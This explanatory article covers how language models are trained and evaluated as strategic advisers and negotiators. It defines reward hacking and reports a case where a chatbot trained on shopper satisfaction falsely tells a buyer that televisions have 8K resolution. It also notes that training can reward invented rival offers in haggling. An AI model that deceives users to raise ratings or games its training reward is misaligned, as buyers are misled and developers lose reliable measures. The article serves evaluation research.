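# Evaluating strategic advice from language models, and the problem of reward hacking

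## How models are trained for strategy, and what reward hacking is

Strategic advice is a recommendation for a decision whose result depends on how other parties act or respond, such as what to offer for a house, when to walk out of a pay negotiation, or whether to match a competitor's price cut. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give such advice, and some negotiate on a user's behalf. The adviser is the model that makes the recommendation, and the advisee is the person or model that decides and bears the result. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it either towards answers that evaluators prefer or towards a higher score computed from the result of a task. Both kinds of training raise a number, but the advice does not always improve with it.

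*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop's chatbot trained on the satisfaction that shoppers reported at the end of the conversation. A shopper, played by a second language model, wants a television with 8K resolution and asks which of three sets has it. The chatbot answers that options A and C do. Neither does. The chatbot had the specifications in its instructions, but the shopper could not see them. Simulated shoppers mostly gave advisers trained this way five out of five. A buyer finds out only after the purchase that the feature is missing.

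### Training on preferences

Developers usually train a model to give strategic advice through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. Second, they have the model produce two answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator, which may be a paid annotator, a user or another language model, picks the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher numbers.

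A comparison contains no number, only a winner. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons in the 1950s, bridges the gap. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

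The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so training leaves their absolute level free, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. A score of 4 therefore means only that evaluators would probably prefer the advice to an answer with a score of 3, not that the advice is good. Suppose that evaluators who cannot check the specifications prefer the false answer "A and C have 8K" to the correct answer "none of them does" 73% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the false answer one point higher, because the error is already in the comparisons.

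The last step needs a brake. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Lambert describes this drift penalty as the most popular form of restraint in RLHF as of 2026. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it was fitted to, and that without a penalty the model being trained can drift away from those answers or collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

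How much protection the penalty gives depends on β. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives the false answer about the televisions 5% of the time and the honest one 95%, and the reward model scores the false answer one point higher. The false answer's probability then rises to 12.5% with β at 1, 74% with β at 0.25, and 99.9% with β at 0.1. The penalty limits how far the model follows the reward model, but it limits improvements as much as mistakes.

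Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the exact solution round, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, which would be very expensive to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, however, and so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley-Terry formula uses nothing but that difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply directly to the language model:

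loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and it weighs most heavily the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Developers need not sample new answers during training, which makes the method much cheaper. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as effective as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding single-turn dialogues.

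DPO simplifies training but keeps the same objective. If the false answer about the televisions wins 73% of the comparisons, DPO favours it too. Lambert notes that such methods remain prone to the same excesses as RLHF.

### What there is to win in a negotiation

The alternative to asking evaluators is to score the result itself, which requires a task whose result a program can calculate. Haggling over a price is a convenient one. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup. Each side has a secret reservation price, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept.

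Say the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the surplus they have to divide is the width of that range, 40. At a price of 70, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10, so the buyer's surplus share is 30/40, or 0.75, and the seller's is 0.25. If the seller's limit were 110, no price would suit both sides, and the right result would be to walk away. Neither party knows at the start which situation it is in.

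Surplus share is measured only when there is a deal, so it can make a stubborn negotiator look better than they are. A buyer who insists on 62 captures 95% of the surplus whenever the seller gives in. If the seller gives in once in four attempts, the buyer's average gain is 9.5, far below the 30 from a reliable deal at 70. Bergemann and colleagues therefore also record the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement.

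When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss, which negotiation scholars call distributive bargaining. Integrative bargaining increases the total gain by trading across issues that the two sides value differently. Suppose early delivery is worth an extra 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5, and they agree on early delivery at a price of 80. The buyer gains 100 + 15 − 80 = 35, and the seller gains 80 − 60 − 5 = 15. Each is 5 better off than under the deal at 70, and the total grows from 40 to 50. According to research that Bergemann and colleagues review, human negotiators routinely overlook trades like this, and one well-documented bias is to assume that the total is fixed.

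The better deal looks worse on two obvious measures, because the buyer pays 10 more and gets a smaller share of the surplus (0.70 instead of 0.75).

### Training on a task reward

A task reward is a training score computed from the result of a task. In mathematics and programming, a checker compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Liu and colleagues observe that this removes the cost and noise of human judgement. However, it works only where someone can specify a correct result, and it often yields a single score at the end of a long chain of steps. For a model that negotiates as the buyer, the buyer's gain can serve as the reward.

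One widely used way to learn from such a score is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning and which Bergemann and colleagues apply to bargaining. The model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at the same task. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

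Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group average is the baseline for comparison. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate the baseline, typically one about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. The buyer's limit is again 100 and the seller's 60.

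| Rollout | Result | Buyer's gain | Gain minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deal at 70 | 30 | +15 | +1.34 |
| 2 | Deal at 80 | 20 | +5 | +0.45 |
| 3 | Deal at 90 | 10 | −5 | −0.45 |
| 4 | No deal | 0 | −15 | −1.34 |

The average gain is 15, and the standard deviation is 11.2 if the sum of the squared deviations is divided by four. Some software divides by three instead, which gives 12.9 and shrinks the outer advantages to ±1.16. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor, the size of the group and the variety of its rewards among the factors that affect the estimate. If all four attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing from the reward. GRPO also keeps the drift penalty as a separate term in the training objective.

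In this basic form, every word in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the model reached the price of 70 partly by inventing a rival offer, training reinforces both the lie and the sensible opening bid, because the reward depends only on the price.

Dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards groups with little variation, as Lambert describes. For example, if four rollouts have gains of 30, 30, 30 and 29, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, even though all four are practically identical. That is a larger penalty than the failed negotiation in the table received. A variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, but it gives less weight to hard tasks on which only a few attempts succeed.

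### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Satisfaction ratings, reward-model scores and surplus shares are proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the intended goal. An adviser's goal is to leave the advisee better off. During training, developers rarely observe whether this has happened, because the outcome shows up late or never, so they optimise something they can observe.

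In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." High ratings and useful advice may go together well enough in ordinary conversations, but training favours whatever raises the rating, including answers that get high ratings without being useful. In the television case, the shopper gave the rating before discovering what the set could do, so the rating measured an expectation that the adviser's own words had shaped.

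Reward hacking means raising the proxy without advancing the intended goal, or while harming it. The term does not imply that the model intends anything; ordinary optimisation is enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Call any rule for choosing actions a policy, and let J₁(π) be the average true reward that policy π earns and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

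J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy ranks π above π′, while the true reward ranks it below. The delivery example meets this condition. Suppose π holds out for a price of 70 and ignores delivery, while π′ accepts a price of 80 in exchange for early delivery. The buyer's true gain is 30 under π and 35 under π′, but the surplus share is 0.75 under π and 0.70 under π′. Training on surplus share would therefore push a buyer's negotiator toward the worse deal.

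An incomplete proxy does not always have this flaw. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second plan is worth twice as much to the owner. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, a plan that scores higher is never worse for the owner. Small omissions can therefore be harmless, but identifying the harmless ones takes care.

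Their main theorem is less comforting. It considers all policies, including those that act partly at random, and shows that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. If the choice is limited to a finite list of policies, there are always some unhackable pairs that meet neither condition. The theorem covers simplified environments with finitely many states, and language models are much messier, so it is better read as a reason for suspicion than as a forecast. The researchers call their definition arguably too strict because it counts reversals that training would be very unlikely to encounter, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

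The formal definition is narrower than the everyday one in one respect, because it excludes cases where the proxy rises and the true reward stays flat, even though the developer gains nothing from that training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a later definition that uses the starting model as the reference policy. A proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to something an evaluator can test, using the trained model in place of the perfect maximiser.

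Bad advice alone does not show reward hacking. If a negotiating model loses track of its limit of 100 and pays 105, it costs the buyer 5, and a reward based on the buyer's gain falls by the same amount. This is ordinary incompetence, because the proxy fell along with the goal. More training on the same reward may well fix it, whereas more training on a hacked proxy is likely to make the hacking worse.

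Chance can also produce a gap between a score and real quality. With results as scattered as those in the table, the average of four negotiations has a standard error of about 6.5, so a rise from 15 to 18 in the next four is little evidence of a real change. Over 400 negotiations with the same spread, the standard error is about 0.65, and luck is a poor explanation for the same rise. Even then, the evaluator has shown only that the proxy went up, and needs a separate measurement to find out whether the advisee is better off.

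Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on the cases it trained on and badly on new ones. Overfitting can be exposed by applying the same measure to new cases. But a model that has over-optimised a proxy, as Lambert explains, really has become better at scoring well on the proxy, so the same reward model will also give it higher scores on new cases. The decline appears only when someone measures the goal itself, and it may appear late. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising, so a real improvement early in training does not guarantee that the finished model will be better.

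## Deciding what counts as better strategic advice

Before testing whether training has improved a model's advice, an evaluator has to decide what counts as better advice. Evaluations often merge four things: how well the model plays when it makes the decision itself, how good its recommendations are, how often people act on them, and how much people like them.

All four diverged in a single experiment. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some decided alone, and others first talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant. When the researchers gave the model the same decision, it donated the whole £97 in all 20 runs. When it advised people, it suggested donating about £37 on average, almost the same as the human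 advisers' £36. Participants rated the model's advice far above the humans', yet they donated £26 on average after talking to the model, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, differences that chance could explain. A donation is not a strategic decision, because nobody responds to it, and it has no correct answer, but the experiment does show that a model's own choice can be a poor guide to what it will recommend.

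Another reason skill at the task is a poor guide is that a less accurate model can be the better adviser if it is strong where a particular expert is weak, as Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice*. A house buyer who has already studied recent sales gains little from an excellent summary of them, but may gain a lot from a cruder model that notices the seller has to move by June. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the value of an AI's information to someone who already knows something can be any multiple of its value alone, from zero upwards.

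### Advice value and its two parts

The measure that matters most to the advisee is the difference the advice makes:

advice value = expected payoff with the advice − expected payoff without it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same difference to value the explanations that accompany AI predictions. Under two assumptions, it splits into the quality of the recommendation and its uptake. Let b be the unaided payoff, q the payoff from following the recommendation, and u the share of the time that the advisee follows it. Then

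advice value = u × (q − b).

Suppose the advisee would earn 40 without help. A recommendation worth 60 that the advisee follows 30% of the time adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average. One worth 50 that the advisee follows 80% of the time adds 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the weaker recommendation helps more. A recommendation worth 30 reduces the average result by 8 if the advisee follows it 80% of the time, but only by 3 at 30%. Training that makes a model more persuasive therefore magnifies the effect of its advice, good or bad. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 75% of the people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o said they followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve.

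The formula assumes that ignored advice has no effect. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan et al., 2024) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers took CICERO, an AI that plays the negotiation board game Diplomacy, and showed its intended moves and messages to human players as suggestions. Novices accepted about a third of the suggested moves and only 6% of the messages, but players did best on turns when they received both. The researchers conclude that reading advice can help even those who do not follow it. Twelve games with 41 players are limited evidence, but the idea is plausible. For example, a buyer who had planned to offer 90 may hear "offer 70" and settle on 75, and an evaluator who records that advice as ignored will miss its effect.

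The formula also assumes that the people who follow the advice are typical of everyone who receives it. Suppose half the advisees would earn 60 on their own and half would earn 20, for an average of 40, and anyone who follows the recommendation earns 50. Even with the same quality and uptake, the effect of the advice depends on who follows it. If a random half follow it, the advice raises average earnings across all advisees by 5. If only the weaker half follow it, it raises them by 15, and if only the stronger half do, it lowers them by 5.

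Random assignment avoids both assumptions. The evaluator randomly chooses who receives advice, then compares the average payoffs of the two groups. People who ignore the advice still count as part of the group that received it. The formula is still useful for explaining the result.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, refine how uptake is measured. They count only cases in which the recommendation differs from the person's own plan, because when the two agree, there is no way to tell whether the advice had any influence. They then separate the loss from following advice too often or too rarely (reliance loss) from the loss from following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). For example, the two halves above could be one person's good and bad negotiating days. The best policy is to follow the advice only on bad days, which earns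 55 on average. Someone who follows it on a random half of days earns 45. They follow the advice as often as they should, so the whole 10-point loss is discrimination loss.

Even sound information can leave an advisee worse off. Amin and colleagues model people who treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, when both rest on the same evidence. For example, a buyer who has seen three high sale prices may treat a high valuation based on those same sales as new evidence and overpay. Advice also takes time to consider, especially when it contradicts the advisee's own judgement, and Wolczynski and colleagues subtract a penalty for that time from the advice's benefit.

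### Separating a good decision from a lucky one

The value of advice is an average over what might happen, but a single negotiation produces only one result. The buyer in the previous section could settle for a reliable gain of 30, or hold out for a gain of 38 and get it one time in four. If the two plans are compared on one negotiation, holding out will look better a quarter of the time, although it is much worse on average. Over ten negotiations, the buyer would have to succeed at least eight times for holding out to come out ahead, which happens about once in 2,400 attempts.

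People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a 1988 experiment on a physician's decision to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents rated the decision 1.66 if the operation succeeded and 0.88 if the patient died. Yet the decision was sounder in the version where the patient died, because the operation's stated risk of death was 2%, compared with 8% in the version where it succeeded. Hindsight ratings, which advisees give after learning how their decision turned out, can expose a false promise, but because of outcome bias they also reward advice that was merely lucky.

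Language models make a similar mistake when they draw lessons from experience. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models the record of a run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance, and had each write a lesson for next time. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full reliability log and chose a tool. It chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases when it also saw the lesson, and in 0.4% when it saw an irrelevant note instead. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could reasonably suggest a fault, so not every switch was an error. An evaluator who uses a model to judge advice should still be wary of showing it the outcome.

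Repeated play is the simplest remedy, but it can take a very large number of games. In the poker tests in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models played 20,000 hands. They played each of 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats the second time so that both models received the same cards.

A correction called AIVAT removes more of the luck by estimating how much each chance event changed a player's expected winnings and subtracting that amount from the result. If a player wins 100 chips after a lucky card raised their expected winnings from 20 to 70, the corrected figure is 50. The original paper, *AIVAT* (2016), proves that the correction introduces no bias and reports that it cuts the data needed by a factor of ten. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction in a poker test with 5,000 hands per model. *PokerSkill*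 (2026) estimates that matching that test's precision without the correction would take about thirty times as many hands, or 150,000, and cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each setup.

When the rules are simple enough, an evaluator can compute the expected payoff instead of sampling. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of participants design pricing rules that then competed for 50 periods. The design screen allowed 67,068 distinct strategies, and the researchers calculated the expected profit for every possible pairing. They could therefore divide what a seller's strategy earned on average by the most that any strategy could have earned against the same opponent. A seller who averages 3 when 4 was possible scores 0.75. The difference between the two amounts, 1, is the seller's regret.

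Regret depends on what the comparison assumes the advisee could have known. If a buyer pays 70 and the seller would have accepted 61, regret in hindsight is 9, but the buyer had no way of knowing the seller's limit. A fairer comparison uses the best choice given the information available at the time. (The "regret rate" that Liang and colleagues report is instead the share of users who said they regretted their decision.) In repeated games, the usual comparison is with the best single choice that the player could have stuck to throughout. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study a player who has advice of unknown accuracy and faces an opponent that learns. They find that, in general, the player cannot guarantee both low regret when the advice is wrong and, when it is roughly right, a payoff close to that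 of someone who commits to a strategy first and lets the opponent adapt. A player who makes little use of the advice may therefore be sensibly cautious.

Even with luck removed, a strategy's payoff depends on the opponent. Provost and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even on average against someone who chooses at random. That includes always playing rock, which an alert opponent would beat every time.

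Companies cannot replay a merger 20,000 times to test the advice they received. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, calls firm performance a "distant and noisy" outcome and proposes studying intermediate qualities, such as the range of options a strategist generates or how well their confidence matches their accuracy. These are proxies too, and a model could learn to produce long lists of useless options. Expert judgement is another substitute, but in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) could not assemble a credible answer key for a set of insurance decisions, because it would have been costly and depended on which experts he asked. He instead measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected-utility reasoning, given its own beliefs and values. This method needs no answer key, but an adviser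 that reasons consistently from false beliefs can still give bad advice.

### Whose goal counts

An evaluator who scores advice by its payoff has to decide whose payoff to count. The advisee's stated aim is the easiest to use, and an evaluator who leaves it unstated may test something else. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told their poker models to maximise expected winnings, because a model could otherwise reasonably play safe to protect its chips. Gu and colleagues suspect that their adviser sometimes gave advice that suited CICERO's aims rather than the player's. It could recommend attacking a country the player hoped to ally with.

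But stated aims are often incomplete. A buyer who asks for the lowest price may, on reflection, prefer to pay 10 more for early delivery that is worth 15 to them. Scoring advice by what the buyer would want on reflection gives credit to an adviser who asks about delivery, but it also lets the evaluator or the model replace what people want with what they supposedly should want. In an experiment, a reasonable compromise is to have advisees put values on the issues before they see any advice, so that the adviser cannot influence the standard the evaluator uses to judge the advice.

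Deciding how to weigh the other side's interests is harder. In the market that Hillenbrand and colleagues built, two sellers each earn 1 per period if they compete fully and 5 if they sustain the highest price, and customers pay the entire difference. A warning against price wars raised prices, and a one-click strategy for matching the rival raised them further, while access to a neutral chatbot made no clear difference. The warning was therefore good advice if judged by the sellers' payoff, but it harmed customers.

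A score that weights everyone's payoff equally cannot distinguish good bargaining advice from bad when price is the only issue, because haggling then only divides a fixed total. The score rises only when advice helps the parties reach a deal or find trades that enlarge the total. For an adviser who works for one side, the natural main measure is therefore the advisee's payoff, with the effect on others reported alongside it.

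An evaluation can treat honesty as a term in the payoff or as a constraint on how the advisee may earn it. Suppose a buyer could lower the price from 80 to 70 by inventing a rival offer, but would lose future business with the seller, worth 40 to the buyer, if the lie were discovered. If the payoff includes only these amounts, lying pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%, and it always pays against someone the buyer will never meet again. In that last case, a fixed penalty of 5 for each lie would not change the recommendation, and a large enough gain would outweigh a larger penalty. A constraint rules out the lie however large the gain. But someone has to define a lie, since keeping one's limit secret is ordinary bargaining, and a model may learn to make misleading statements that the definition does not cover.

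Future relations fit better as a term, because people trade them against money. A buyer may sensibly give up 5 today to keep a reliable supplier. The two considerations sometimes support the same choice. In one of the Diplomacy games, a player had just seized Warsaw from Russia, and the adviser suggested feigning ignorance to Russia. The player instead asked Turkey for support and held the city.

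### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The advisee's satisfaction, before or after the result is known | Before: faults the advisee cannot yet see. After: the difference between skill and luck |
| Expert judgement | Whether informed people endorse the recommendation, given what was known at the time | Uptake, and errors that the experts share |
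| Uptake | How often the advisee drops their own plan for the recommended one | Whether the change helped, and any influence short of full acceptance |
| Payoff | The advisee's result; compared with an unaided group over many trials, it gives the advice value | Luck in small samples, lies, harm to others, and any aim without a number attached |
| Regret | How far the result fell short of the best available choice | What the advisee would have achieved without advice |

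## Building a negotiation test with payoffs that can be checked

An evaluator can compute payoff and regret only in a game where they know things the players do not. Haggling over a price works well because each side's secret limit is a single number and the evaluator can choose both. The evaluator can later use the same game to score a model's advice to another player.

### Setting up the game

Bergemann and colleagues start from 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon product listings, each with a low price L and a high price H. For every negotiation, a program draws the seller's reservation price at random between 0.6L and 0.9L, and the buyer's between 0.4L and H + 0.1(H − L). For example, a hair dryer in the catalogue has sold for between $365 and $430, so its seller's reservation price falls between $219 and $329 and its buyer's between $146 and $436. A deal can benefit both sides in about 56% of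 draws for the hair dryer and about 65% over the whole catalogue. Both players can look up the historical prices.

Drawing new numbers each time also stops a model from reciting a memorised answer. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked a 9-billion-parameter model how each of two opponents should play a game. The model did well on textbook games with familiar names. On anonymous tables of random payoffs, it came close to the optimal strategies in only 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts. With 50 games of each size, the percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to be chance.

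Bargaining in ordinary conversation is hard to score because a remark like "I could see 950 working" could be an offer, a hint or a guess about the market. Players in Bergemann and colleagues' environment therefore act through tool calls, which are structured commands that a program can read. They have separate commands to make a binding offer, accept or reject one, send a free-text message, and quit. Players can argue and bluff in their messages, but only the other commands decide the outcome. A negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

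In one sample negotiation over a used laptop, the buyer's limit is $1,200 and the seller's is $900. The seller opens at $1,400, and the buyer complains about the price and offers $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050, and the seller accepts. Each gains $150. In another, the buyer's limit is $850 and the seller's is $1,100. The seller asks for $1,300 and the buyer offers $800. Each side then states its limit in a message, and the buyer quits. Both gain nothing, which is the right result because no price satisfies both limits.

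### Scoring more than the deal

Let b be the buyer's limit, s the seller's and p the agreed price. Then

buyer's payoff = b − p and seller's payoff = p − s,

and both payoffs are zero if there is no deal. The formal definition sets the payoff at minus infinity for a player who agrees to a price beyond their own limit. One such deal would swamp any average, so it makes sense to count these cases separately. The violation rate does this: it is the share of negotiations in which a player accepts a price worse than their own limit. Surplus share and deal rate complete the set of measures.

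Deal rate is the easiest of these measures to report, but also the easiest to misread, because it ignores how much of the surplus the buyer captures. Suppose every negotiation has a surplus of 40. An eager buyer always closes and captures a surplus share of 0.30, so it earns 12 on average. A selective buyer closes only 60% of the time but captures a share of 0.75 when it does. It earns 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, or 0.45 of the available surplus, yet a ranking by deal rate would put the eager buyer first.

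Multiplying surplus share by deal rate gives the right order, and Bergemann and colleagues rank their models this way, but the product gives every negotiation equal weight. A buyer who captures 90% of a surplus of 10 and 20% of a surplus of 100 has an average share of 55%, but has captured 26% of the total surplus. If the amounts matter, the evaluator should divide the buyer's total gain by the total surplus.

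The case against deal rate is stronger when the test includes negotiations in which the buyer should walk away. Suppose that in a third of the negotiations the buyer should pay at most 100 and the seller will accept no less than 110, and that the eager buyer still agrees to pay 112. The eager buyer's average payoff across the whole test falls from 12 to 4. The selective buyer walks away from all of these negotiations and averages 12, yet its overall deal rate is 40% and the eager buyer's is 100%. A test needs such scenarios to detect a model that has simply learned to say yes. But because a deal is a good result only when both sides can gain, a deal rate that combines the two kinds of scenario has no clear meaning, and the evaluator should report them separately.

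### What the tournament found

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five leading models of 2025, since overtaken by newer ones: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, for 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 items, 400 with a beneficial deal available and 200 without, making 15,000 negotiations in total. The table covers the items with a beneficial deal available, and the score is surplus share multiplied by deal rate.

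| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Score as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Score as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles as well as the highest surplus share. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its own limit on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly, giving up 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its limit in each round. A seller with a limit of 60 following this pattern exactly would open at 182 and then ask for 115, 85 and 71. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model. The researchers interpret the selling pattern as price discrimination, in which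 a high opening followed by staged concessions lets the seller find out how much each buyer will pay. o3 took 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% against a copy of itself.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining room per round and negotiated for the fewest rounds, yet it had the lowest deal rate (86.4%) and the lowest surplus share of any buyer. The weakness was specific to buying, since the same model closed 94.9% of its deals as a seller and did about as well as GPT-4.1.

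The stronger models were also more consistent across items of different value. The researchers divided the negotiations into five groups by the buyer's price limit. o3 captured between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every group, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 17% in the lowest group to 30% in the highest. A higher limit usually means a wider range of acceptable prices, and mistakes in bargaining do less harm when the range is wide. An evaluator who tests only expensive goods could therefore easily miss a weak negotiator.

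These patterns suggest that a high opening causes good results, but they do not prove it. There are only five models, and o3 differs from the others in much more than its first offer. The instructions also recommended aggressive openings, shrinking concessions and a readiness to walk away, so the tournament measures, at least in part, how well models carry out a strategy they have been given. It is weaker evidence of whether they would have found that strategy themselves.

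In the 200 hopeless scenarios, most models stayed within their limits most of the time. Most of the exceptions occurred against o3. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 broke its own limit in at most 0.5%. An evaluator needs to record which side broke its limit, because a sale below the seller's limit may be a good deal for the buyer.

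### A counterpart with known rules

When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the model under test or from its opponent. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the opponent with a program that follows fixed rules. The evaluator knows the program's limit, its urgency and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, but the model under test has to infer them. The program never accepts an offer beyond its limit, and it is more likely to accept one within the limit if the offer is better or time is running out. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages but cannot change its moves. Every model faces the same 1,800 negotiations, each over a single price.

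Because the rules are known, the researchers can also calculate a reference strategy by working backwards from the final round, and then measure how far each model falls short. They report six main measures:

- the surplus captured over all negotiations where a deal is possible, counting a failure as zero
- the deal rate in those negotiations
- the surplus share when there is a deal
- the rate of deals in scenarios where no deal can benefit both sides
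- the error in the model's estimates of the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance
- the rate of serious rule violations, such as an offer beyond the model's own limit

Deal rate was almost useless for telling strong models apart. Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the feasible deals, but the surplus they captured ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Of these twelve, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate (99.9%) and the lowest surplus, while Z.AI's GLM-5.1 had the lowest deal rate (95.1%) and the second-highest surplus. A crude program that conceded 30% of the distance to its limit with each offer also closed 99.9% of its deals, but captured a surplus of just 0.39.

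The hopeless scenarios were nearly as easy. Twelve models never struck a deal in them, and the thirteenth did in 0.17% of cases. This result is only partly reassuring because the program never breaks its own limit. Zhang and colleagues can therefore catch a model that gives way, but not one that pushes a weaker opponent into a bad deal, as o3 did. The reference strategy is also best only against this program, and the researchers do not present it as the best way to bargain with people.

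Fixed rules make it possible to isolate particular weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues compared counterparts whose messages reflected their stance with similar ones whose messages revealed nothing about it. All 13 models captured less surplus when they had the extra information, even though it should have helped. The drop ranged from 0.009 to 0.063, and for nine of the models it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them play erratically.

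### Several issues and private weights

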